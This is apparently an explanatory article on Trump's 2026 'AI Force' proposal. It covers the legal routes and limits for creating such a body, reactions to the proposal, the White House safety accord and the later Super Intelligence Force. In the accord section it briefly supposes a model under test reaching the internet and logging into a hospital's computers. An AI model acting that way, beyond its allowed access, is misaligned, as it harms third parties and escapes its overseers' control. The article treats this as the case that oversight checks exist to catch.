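Section 125 also lets the secretary assign the development and use of new weapons to any service or military department, which could have helped Trump. Hegseth could have put the Army, for example, in charge of a new AI-guided weapon. It is less clear that a general-purpose chatbot counts as a weapon.

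The other provision is broader. If the president decides that hostilities or an imminent threat of them make it necessary, the Pentagon can transfer or combine any function, including those that Congress has assigned to a particular service. The United States was at war with Iran in 2026, so Trump could have invoked this provision, but he would have had to decide that the war made an AI reorganisation necessary. That would have been hard to justify, though courts are usually reluctant to second-guess a president on such questions. The change would have lasted only until he determined that the hostilities, or the threat, had ended. It would also have moved functions between existing bodies without adding a seventh service to the list of armed forces.

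### Offices and task forces outside the Pentagon

Presidents could once restructure civilian agencies by sending Congress a reorganisation plan, which took effect unless Congress objected. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency this way in 1970. Congress let the power lapse in 1984, and since then a president who wants a new department or regulator has needed an ordinary law.

A president can still use an executive order to create an office within the White House staff or convene a task force. Such a body's powers depend on who belongs to it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers could do this because the Justice Department already had the power to sue. A task force of presidential advisers would have no comparable authority. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International,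 2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have.

#### Temporary organisations

Task forces usually borrow their staff, but a president who wants to hire people quickly can create a "temporary organization" under section 3161 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Employment and compensation of employees*. The president can give the organization no more than three years to carry out a specific study or project, and it must close when the work is finished.

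In return, its head can skip many of the usual hiring rules. The U.S. Code lets the head appoint as many people as the work requires, for up to three years with a possible two-year extension. Other agencies can lend staff and keep paying them. Most salaries may not exceed the top of the ordinary civil service scale, a little under $200,000 a year, which is low for a leading AI researcher.

The head may also accept volunteers, which federal law otherwise mostly forbids. An AI company could lend its engineers for free, but the criminal laws on conflicts of interest would apply to them as if they were federal employees. An engineer from Anthropic, for example, probably could not help decide whether the government should investigate Anthropic or OpenAI.

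An AI Force of this kind could have written a report, tested a set of models or designed a system for reporting accidents. But the job Trump described in his post, to "watch over" the industry "as it grows", has no obvious end and would be hard to present as a specific project.

#### The Department of Government Efficiency

Trump had used this section of the law before. In November 2024 he announced a Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, under Elon Musk and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy, to cut federal spending and staff. Only Congress can create a department, and in the announcement Trump described a body that would advise the government from outside.

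Trump built something quite different, and Ramaswamy had already left by then. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order renaming the US Digital Service, a team of technologists that Barack Obama had set up in 2014 to improve government websites. It became the US DOGE Service and kept its initials. Inside it, Trump used section 3161 to create a temporary organisation that was to close on 4 July 2026. He also told each agency to form its own DOGE team of at least four people.

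Renaming an existing office gave DOGE a budget, staff and a place in the White House on its first day. Its teams had modest formal authority. They had influence because they worked inside agencies whose heads could cancel contracts and dismiss people, and because everyone knew the president backed them. That influence fell after Musk left. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director who later joined the Super Intelligence Force, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

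Trump could have built an AI Force the same way. He could, for example, have renamed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which a January 2021 law placed in the White House science office to coordinate federal work on AI. With some borrowed engineers and a team in each agency, it could have started within weeks. It would have been much better at changing how the government uses AI than at controlling companies, because companies do not work for the president.

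### Limits on the civilian routes

#### Appointments

A president can choose advisers freely but cannot give them the powers of a government office. Under the Appointments Clause in Article II, the Senate must confirm the principal "Officers of the United States". For lower-ranking officers, Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint them alone. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. That case concerned election commissioners who could make binding rules and sue people for breaking them.

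An AI czar would be an officer in this sense if the czar could order a company to stop training a model, but not if the job were only to hold meetings and write memos for Trump. Congress would first have to create an office with the power to give such orders.

Elon Musk's role in DOGE tested this limit. The administration told a court that Musk was only a presidential adviser and had no authority to make decisions himself. In March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Musk had probably acted as an officer without a proper appointment when DOGE helped to close the headquarters of the US Agency for International Development. An appeals court suspended Chuang's order ten days later. A president can reduce the risk of such a challenge by choosing people who already hold Senate-confirmed posts and having each use the powers of that post.

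#### Money

A new White House body can start with borrowed staff and existing funds, but under a 1944 rule, an agency that has existed for more than a year cannot use other agencies' money without specific approval from Congress. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia wrote the rule with Franklin Roosevelt's Fair Employment Practice Committee in mind. Roosevelt had created the committee by executive order to fight racial discrimination in war industries, and it closed in 1946 after Congress stopped funding it.

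For many years Congress has also barred agencies from jointly financing a board, council or similar group unless a law specifically approves it. Agencies can still pay their own officials to attend such a group's meetings, but a task force that wants a shared staff and its own headquarters soon has to ask Congress for money.

Presidents have found ways around Congress's control of spending. In 2019 the Pentagon moved about $2.5 billion between accounts to help build Trump's border wall after Congress had refused the full amount he wanted, and the Supreme Court let the work continue during the lawsuit. A determined president could probably keep a small AI Force going for some time, but paying thousands of people year after year would be much harder.

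#### The AI companies

No executive order could have given the AI Force a general power to command private companies. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power to do so. Those mills were making steel for a war already under way, so an order to OpenAI or Google based on a possible future danger would be at least as hard to defend.

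The president has narrower powers under existing statutes. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, as it did with Anthropic in June, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive practices. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. He could have issued a similar order, although critics had argued that Biden was stretching a law meant for supplies such as steel and ammunition.

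Companies can also cooperate voluntarily. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a Commerce Department institute test their models before release. An AI Force could have relied on such agreements from its first day, but companies can withdraw from them, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to withdraw.

### Soldiers and civilian law

If the AI Force had been military, the Posse Comitatus Act would have been another obstacle to its members "looking for BAD". The act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Congress passed it in 1878, after federal troops had policed parts of the South for years. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, but prosecutions have been extremely rare, and the act is enforced mainly through lawsuits and the Pentagon's own rules.

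Much of the case law comes from the 1973 siege at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, where the Army helped federal agents surround Native American activists. Judges applied slightly different tests for whether soldiers had taken a direct part in law enforcement or exercised power over civilians. Lending equipment was usually acceptable, but making arrests or conducting searches was not.

An AI Force analyst who found stolen AI models on a foreign server could generally tell the FBI, because Congress has authorised the armed forces to share such information. The analyst could probably also explain to agents how the theft worked. But soldiers generally could not search a company's offices, seize its computers or question its staff as part of a criminal investigation. The military also could not prosecute a civilian thief, because the Supreme Court has found courts-martial of civilians unconstitutional,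 at least for those not accompanying the armed forces in the field.

The exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act would not help much. The best-known, the Insurrection Act, lets the president use troops to put down rebellions. Other laws let the president use the military to enforce civil rights, according to the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*. Fraud committed with a chatbot is not rebellion, and in most cases it is not a civil rights matter.

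A new service would seem to fall outside the Posse Comitatus Act until Congress added it, because the act covers the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force by name, according to the U.S. Code. Congress added the Space Force only on 27 December 2021, two years after creating it, and added the Navy and the Marine Corps at the same time. The omission would probably make little practical difference, because the Pentagon has its own rules against service members taking a direct part in searches and arrests, and it applied them to the Navy and the Marine Corps long before 2021. Still, it would be sensible for an AI Force bill to amend the act.

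Congress could also give the AI Force police powers, as it has done for the Coast Guard, an armed service whose members board ships and arrest smugglers. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover the Coast Guard. If Trump meant both the comparison with the Space Force and the search for "BAD" literally, a similar service for AI would come closest to what he described, and he would have needed Congress to create it. If he mainly wanted to catch criminals, he could have had the attorney general assign more prosecutors and FBI agents to AI cases within days.

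## How the proposal was received, 19 September to 3 October

Trump's post surprised the AI industry. Four industry representatives told Politico that afternoon that the White House had not widely informed companies beforehand, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Tech Industry Scratches Its Head Over Trump's 'AI Force' Proposal* (2026). "Nobody knows what the idea even is", one of them said. All four spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to comment publicly. Their account does not rule out that a few well-connected executives knew in advance.

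The White House did not immediately answer when The Washington Post asked whether the new body would be military or civilian. *The White House will not say what Trump's AI Force is* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it still had not answered two days after the announcement. Supporters and critics had to supply the details themselves. Klippenstein compared the proposal to a Rorschach test, in which people see in an inkblot what is already on their minds.

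### Whether it would regulate AI or promote it

One of the four representatives could not tell whether the new body would write more rules for AI or recommend ways to help the industry grow. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, an industry-aligned group, hoped it would recommend ways to support growth. Barkley told Politico that any AI Force or czar should have "one job": keeping the field open so that companies of every size could compete. Barkley argued that existing law could deal with bad actors and that requiring permission would stifle developers.

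This is close to what Trump wrote, but it would leave the AI Force with little to do. If the courts handle the bad actors and nobody writes new rules, the only work left is to stop other people's rules, and Trump already had a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

That task force might soon have had a new target, because on 18 September, the day before the post, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered experts to help the state draft AI safety laws and reporting rules. These might require safety auditors inside the leading AI companies and emergency "kill switches" for their most advanced models. Newsom's office said Trump and Congress were "asleep at the wheel". The auditors resemble the outside evaluators Dario Amodei had asked for six days earlier.

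Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also taken their positions before Trump posted. Sanders had called for a pause and Ocasio-Cortez for safety standards. Both wanted binding limits, so Trump's promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry could not satisfy either of them. But Democrats were still divided over AI, as Pantazi noted, so they had no single alternative to the AI Force.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a progressive coalition of technology companies, told Politico that Trump felt pressure to say something about AI but had just spent several days calling the whole thing a hoax. The technology reporter Ashley Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, called the promise of a czar an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity, and saw little reason to think it would work. The administration's usual defence, that the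 leading AI companies could police themselves, had become harder to argue once the heads of those companies were asking governments for help.

### The supporters

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee and a former Navy commander, welcomed the proposal. He said it put a needed focus on speeding up innovation and cutting through barriers. China was moving fast, he said, and America needed to move faster. His committee writes the House's version of the yearly defence law, so his support would have been useful if Trump had asked for a new military service. But McCormick praised an "AI Force Czar", a title that, as Klippenstein observed, suggests a civilian.

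In the statement Klippenstein quoted, McCormick did not say how the AI Force would make anyone faster. The force might have sped up permits for power plants or pushed the military to buy AI sooner, but it might also have slowed things down for a year or two while officials argued over staff and budgets. Competition with China is a serious reason to want a government that understands AI, but people can cite it for almost any proposal, including a Cyber Force or a bigger research budget.

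Leah Siskind saw a more specific purpose for the AI Force, calling it "a key vehicle" for building up AI expertise in the Defence Department and the rest of the government. She works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the hawkish think tank that had published the detailed case for a Cyber Force in 2024. In July, Siskind (2026) had written in *China's Sputnik moment* that today's equivalent of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, was an AI model trained in China.

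The government is short of expertise, but it already had a programme to address this. In December 2025 the administration began hiring about 1,000 engineers and other specialists for a US Tech Force, to work in federal agencies for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies agreed to collaborate, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025).

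Siskind could fairly reply that two years is short. An engineer may spend the first few months learning how an agency works and leave soon after becoming useful, whereas a permanent service could offer a career. The risk is that the service would recruit AI specialists from the agencies that most need them. Gathering experts in one organisation is an odd approach if the aim is expertise across the whole government.

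Guillaume Verdon, a former Google researcher who runs the AI hardware start-up Extropic, proposed a third job for the AI Force, buying defences. He wrote on X that work on AI cyberdefence and biodefence "should be a contract from the US AI Force", with strict security clearances and export controls. Verdon is also a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, which makes his call for tight controls on this work more striking.

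Verdon's concern was reasonable, because a model that finds holes in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief, and research on detecting a dangerous virus may help someone hide one. But he wanted the rule to cover "any sort" of such work, which would include much ordinary computer security. Banks and software companies do this work every day, and they have to tell customers about flaws to get them fixed. Security clearances also generally require American citizenship, which many of the best AI researchers in the United States do not have. A narrower rule, covering work on the most dangerous pathogens or on military networks, would be easier to defend, but the government could apply it through the contracts it already signs.

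### The doubters

Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told Defense One that the Space Force comparison was "the shape of an answer, but without the substance". He said Congress could give the Space Force a doctrine, a budget and a personnel system, but "there's no equivalent for AI".

Reiner's claim is too strong if taken literally, because Congress could give an AI Force a budget and a personnel system at any time. Reiner probably meant that these would have no distinct body of work to support. Officers can write a doctrine for protecting satellites, but a doctrine for AI would have to cover choosing targets, ordering spare parts, reading X-rays and translating intercepted phone calls, which have little in common except the software.

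An industry representative told Politico they feared that Trump would use the AI Force to bypass the civilian agencies that could regulate AI and "use the Pentagon to try and dominate it". The fear had some basis, since the Pentagon had tried to blacklist Anthropic earlier in the year. But a military service would have no authority over civilian companies. The Pentagon already had influence over them, mostly because it is a large customer that can take its business elsewhere.

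Klippenstein, an independent journalist who often writes about the national security agencies, worried about secrecy. He is sceptical that AI will cause an apocalypse, and thought the argument about extinction distracted people from a contest over money and control. He expected experts and politicians to spend decades on conferences, guardrails and treaties, as they had with nuclear weapons, while the military built AI weapons in secret. He also expected officials to tell the public that the weapons were a matter of national security and none of their business.

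Klippenstein's main evidence that the industry wanted this was Verdon's post. He wrote that some technology leaders were asking for a place in the "black budget", the secret part of military spending, and that Verdon wanted AI development locked "behind classified doors". Verdon had asked for less. He named two kinds of defensive work, and a contract can require security clearances without being secret itself.

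Klippenstein also claimed that a consensus had quickly formed for a military body, but the views he quoted do not support this. Reiner doubted the idea, Siskind wanted expertise in civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted a coordinator in the White House.

His worry about secrecy is still reasonable, though how much it applies depends on the kind of body created. The Space Force publishes a budget request and its chief testifies in public, even if much of the detail is classified. An agency like the NSA, which Klippenstein mentioned as another possibility, would be far more secretive. The military also did not need an AI Force to develop AI weapons in secret. The Pentagon was running several AI projects without a new service, and had disclosed their existence only in January.

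### A field of operations or a tool

Reiner's objection raises the broader question of whether AI is a domain or a tool for a military. Military planners use "domain" to mean a place where forces operate and where each side can try to shut the other out. Land, sea, air and space are domains, and the Pentagon has treated cyberspace as one since 2011. The comparison with the Space Force makes sense if AI is a domain too. But if it is a tool, like radio or the computer, every service needs its own people who are good at using it.

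#### The case for a domain

The case for an AI service starts with the worry that the existing services could neglect AI, as supporters of the Space Force said the Air Force had neglected space. A contributor to *Does America Need a Space Force?*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, blamed the fighter pilots who largely ran the Air Force. Similarly, an admiral with a fixed budget may buy AI as an accessory for ships and cut it when the ships cost too much. Generals in a separate AI service would owe their careers to AI and would fight for it.

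Supporters could also point to changes in military space after the Space Force was created in 2019. Space forces came under one chain of command. The Pentagon's total funding for space also rose, from $12.6 billion in fiscal 2018 to $32.9 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Embracing Space Force Exceptionalism*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The new service probably deserves some credit for the increase. But the figures are not adjusted for inflation and start two years before the Space Force existed, and Chinese and Russian threats to satellites would have pushed spending up in any case.

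The best argument for an AI Force is that fighting enemy AI agents may become a profession in its own right, as flying did, if swarms of agents attack and defend faster than people can follow. On 14 September, five days before the post, Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reported experts' warnings that the US military must work out how to combat enemy agents that are fast and reckless and may not have the same human oversight as American ones. The July attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what this could look like. Officers don't learn this work by commanding a tank battalion or a submarine, and a military that left it to part-timers in each service could lose badly to one that trained specialists from the start.

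This is a good argument for having specialists but a weaker one for an AI Force, because the agents would be fighting on computer networks and Cyber Command already has teams for that. It is probably a better argument for improving Cyber Command, or for creating the Cyber Force that senators had turned down in June.

#### The case for a tool

On the other hand, the military was already using AI. The Pentagon wanted to become an "AI-first fighting force" and had signed contracts with several companies to spread their systems through the whole military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). Nextgov reported that GenAI.mil, which gives the Pentagon's staff access to commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July. That is more than the number of Americans on active duty, although the users include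 civilians.

Nearly everyone in the military uses satellites too, so the large number of AI users does not settle whether AI should have a separate service. The difference is who needs the expertise. A soldier can follow a GPS signal without knowing anything about orbits, because the people running the satellites do the difficult part from a base in Colorado. An analyst who uses AI to find targets has to know both the model and the battlefield to notice when the model has misidentified a school bus as a troop carrier, so the military cannot hand the difficult part to a separate service.

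The Air Force was dealing with this problem that month. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), getting Air Force commanders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether an agent may reroute a tanker aircraft on its own or only suggest it. Those who fly tankers and those who depend on them for fuel are best placed to decide. An AI Force could advise them, but it would first need to learn their work, and then the Navy's and the Army's.

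A separate service might even slow the military's adoption of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* described a "scaling trap", in which large organisations run impressive trials of AI that never become part of everyday work. It counted the Pentagon among them, and argued that adoption would decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. If so, adoption is stalling inside the ordinary units, and an AI Force could encourage their commanders to treat AI as another service's job.

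Some critics thought even the Space Force was created too soon. The Cato Institute's *Space Force* pointed out that creating the Air Force in 1947 set off bitter conflict between the services, even though it began with hundreds of thousands of people, several years of battle experience and a coherent doctrine. An AI Force would have started with much less than either the Air Force or the Space Force.

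The tool argument is stronger for most of what the military does with AI. It leaves out some specialised work, such as testing models before anyone relies on them, protecting them from theft and running the computers they need, but a defence agency could do all of that.

Whether something is a domain also doesn't by itself determine whether it needs its own service. Cyberspace is a domain without one, and the Marine Corps fights on land, at sea and in the air. A better test is whether a group's work is so different that it needs its own training and promotions, and whether the other services could manage without that group. Space operators passed this test reasonably well, but most military users of AI in September 2026 would have failed both parts.

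### Kratsios's case for a White House coordinator

Kratsios told Fox News that it was "really critical" to have someone at the White House coordinating AI policy, because the implications of AI "spread across so many different agencies".

The summer's disputes between departments had given him plenty of evidence. Axios also reported in June that Thomas Lind, the national cyber director's head of policy, planned to leave. Kovacevich, who was not an ally of the administration, made much the same diagnosis as Kratsios. He said the White House had been "making up AI policy as it goes" since David Sacks left, and had missed having an organised leader.

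Klippenstein was unimpressed and said it was no surprise that a White House official wanted the AI Force in the White House. Kratsios may also have had a personal interest, because he was reportedly a candidate for czar. Neither point makes Kratsios wrong. Disputes between two departments do have to go to someone above both, and the chief of staff has many other duties.

A better objection is that Kratsios ran the White House science office, where Congress had already placed an office for coordinating federal AI work in 2021. If coordination was still poor five years later, the coordinating office probably lacked authority, and a new czar would have had more only if Trump backed the czar's decisions against his own cabinet. Kratsios's argument also supports appointing a czar and perhaps a few staff, but not creating a force of any kind.

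### The contest for czar

The czar's job attracted more practical interest than the AI Force, perhaps because the role was more familiar. On 21 September, Curi reported that officials and executives were already competing for it, and named five people to watch.

| Contender | Position in September 2026 | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | First employee of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
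| Sriram Krishnan | Former White House AI adviser | Also worked at Andreessen Horowitz; continued Sacks's work after he left |
| Chamath Palihapitiya | Founder of the investment firm Social Capital | Former senior Facebook executive; hosts a podcast with Sacks and others |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Helped handle the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon chief technology officer | Former Uber executive; public face of the Pentagon's fight with Amodei |

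Curi thought Michael would be an easy fit if the AI Force went to the Pentagon. From Anthropic's point of view, he would also have been the most hostile choice. People close to Sacks said he was unlikely to return, though he still talked to Trump and argued for light regulation.

Financial conflicts of interest were an obstacle for anyone from the industry. Special government employees, who work part-time as Sacks had, may not work "personally and substantially" on matters in which they have a financial interest. An AI czar's decisions could affect the value of almost any technology company, so an investor would have to sell many holdings first. Sacks had taken steps to sell some of his for this reason.

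Conflicts of interest were a bigger problem for people at Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic perhaps as early as November. An executive who took the job might have had to give up shares just before they could become very valuable. Curi expected these conflicts to make Trump more likely to choose someone already in the government, who might keep another job as well.

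The next favourite for AI czar, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, fitted that description. He had long been central to the administration's AI policy. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) named him on 22 September. He had recently discussed with China a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents, according to *Scott Bessent Emerges as Trump's Possible AI Czar* (Davis, 2026), a summary of that report. Kratsios and Kupor were also under consideration. The White House dismissed reports about appointments it had not announced as "baseless speculation".

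Bessent's candidacy lasted three days. On 25 September, Trump wrote on social media that Bessent would stay at the Treasury, as The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026) reported. Trump also said Bessent did not want the job. The job would have been a heavy load for someone already running the Treasury and negotiating with China.

Gold (2026), in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*, found no concrete steps by 29 September towards creating the AI Force or appointing an AI czar, and thought it unclear whether either was a White House priority. Reporters still disagreed about what the AI Force was. Gold described it as a "task force", while Curi (2026), in *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*, called it a new government agency. Curi also noted that nobody had spelled out the czar's duties.

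Trump told reporters the same day that he wanted to choose someone within three or four days. He kept roughly to that. By the evening of 3 October, Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) was relaying reports that Jay Clayton, who was not among Curi's five, had been given the job.

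## From AI Force to Super Intelligence Force, October to December 2026

On Tuesday 29 September, Trump hosted a White House lunch for the heads of several of the largest American AI companies. Executives of six companies signed a short safety agreement with him. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to stop calling the technology artificial intelligence. On 3 October, reporters identified Jay Clayton as the new AI czar, and the next day Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton in charge.

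### The White House accord

After the closed-door lunch, Trump joined the executives and House Speaker Mike Johnson on the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour. He compared the agreement to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at its developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which both build AI models and rent out the computers that run them, were not among the six companies that signed.

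Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of checks under the accord, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models do not hack into other systems.
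2. **An internal checking team.** Its members confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model under test reaches the internet and logs into a hospital's computers. The controls should have blocked it or raised an alarm. If they did neither, the internal team should find out why and the outside auditor should check the team's findings. The directors should then require a fix, even if it delays a profitable release.

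Large American companies already check their accounts in much the same way. Under a 2002 law passed after the Enron scandal, managers of listed companies assess their own financial controls, an outside auditor examines the controls of the larger ones, and independent directors oversee the auditor. But accountants work to detailed common standards, a public body inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. AI evaluators have nothing comparable. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but until those exist, an auditor would mostly judge each company against its own rules.

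The accord is also much weaker than what Amodei asked for on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, and companies to improve their models more slowly. Under the terms Mascellino reported, the auditor examines the controls, and there is no limit on how fast companies may improve their models. Amodei signed anyway but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, the former AI czar, was more satisfied and wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

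In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development. The second result is a small majority for Amodei's position. The polls published in the week of Trump's "hoax" posts did not include that question.

### What could enforce it

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations but set no date, and Mascellino found no new regulatory requirements in the agreement.

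Moral pressure from a president can work, particularly on companies that want government contracts and power for their data centres, but only if the president is willing to embarrass people he likes. The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a reason to want someone other than Trump to do the checking, though it does not show that he went easy on OpenAI.

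Two existing kinds of law might give the accord some indirect force. The first is consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often pursued those that broke their published privacy promises. In principle it could do the same to an AI company that advertised independent audits and never had any. The company would reply that it made a general promise to the president, and that no customer relied on it. The commission would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the promise in its marketing.

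The other is securities law. Basu reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that in a leaked prospectus it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders could sue a listed company that falsely told investors its safety audits were in place. However, neither kind of law would do much about a company that carried out every audit, described them honestly and still trained a dangerous model.

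### "Super Intelligence"

Trump complained about the name "artificial intelligence" on 19 September, a few hours before he announced the AI Force. His executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), replaced the term with "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents throughout the executive branch, but not the wording of statutes. Trump later called anyone who still used the old term "the enemy".

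The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code already gives "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This definition plausibly covers spam filters and programs that suggest films.

AI researchers had long used "superintelligence", normally as one word, for hypothetical systems that surpass the best human minds. Trump's broader use is easy to confuse with this one, which could matter in a law. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, for example, would also outlaw spam filters if Congress passed it with Trump's definition.

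*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump called on Congress to adopt "super intelligence" in law and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Counted from the day of the order, the 60 days ended on 28 November. Existing legal definitions stay as they are until Congress acts. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy and AI professionals, Dickey expected difficulties for people who run AI compliance programmes, because they have to follow laws about "artificial intelligence" while dealing with agencies that use a different term.

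Congress showed little sign of cooperating. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote on 1 December that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for the most advanced models, those at or close to real superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed an order on 30 September, one day after Trump's, telling state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government did.

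In early December, Giella found that federal agencies had mostly complied, but not consistently. The State Department called a supply-chain agreement its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but used "AI" four times further down the same web page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

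Trump was still defending the name on 4 December. "It's not artificial, it's super", he said, adding that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The call for care was a small concession from his position in September, when he had called the fears about AI a hoax, though it may have been only a joke about the word.

### The announcement of 4 October

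On the White House driveway, Trump had also said that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools and that he would soon name an official to lead White House policy on AI. He did not say how either plan related to the AI Force.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force the following Sunday on his social media platform. It was to coordinate the federal government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It would also reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

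In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, relayed by Political Wire, Clayton said Trump had asked for a group to make sure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the American people's interests came first. Those aims can conflict, since a rule that delays a new model might protect the public but reduce the United States' lead. Neither Trump nor Clayton explained which aim would take priority in such a case.

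Four officials lead the task force, and the national cyber director also has a defined job in it. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Most of what is known about the division of work comes from *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

| Official | Main post | Part in the task force | What the main post adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
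| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; runs the working group on the accord with Cairncross | Intelligence on foreign AI programmes and on attempts to steal American models |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon chief technology officer | Vice chair; builds a system for companies to report incidents | The Pentagon's AI office and its influence as a customer |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | One of the four leaders | Power to investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices |
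| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | One of the four leaders | Federal hiring |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Runs the working group on the accord with Clayton | Coordination of cyber policy |

Kupor, Michael and Cairncross were among the five contenders for czar on Curi's September list. Trump chose none of the five for the top job but gave work to these three.

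The group was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. That made sense in October, since she could settle a dispute between the Pentagon and the Treasury that Clayton could not. But Wiles left the job soon after the task force was created, and The Information then reported that the White House was trying to fill a "void" in AI and cyber policy.

### No order, budget or staff

Reporters who covered the announcement and the first meeting mentioned no executive order setting up the task force, and no budget or staff of its own. Trump had signed an order to rename the technology, but apparently did not think he needed one to set up the task force.

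Trump probably didn't need an executive order to set up the group, since a president can ask his own officials to meet, and they can bring their staff. The lack of an order makes the group harder for outsiders to follow, because executive orders are normally published and a president's instructions to his officials need not be. The group can also meet in private, because the law that requires government advisory committees to hold open meetings does not apply to groups made up entirely of federal officials, as this one is.

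The task force has only the powers its members already hold. Clayton must either persuade a company to change its behaviour or find a member with the legal authority to require the change.

### Whether it was the AI Force renamed

It is natural to assume that the Super Intelligence Force was the AI Force with a new name. Trump promised a force and a czar on 19 September, and 15 days later he announced a force led by someone the press called the czar. In between, he ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which turns "AI Force" into "Super Intelligence Force".

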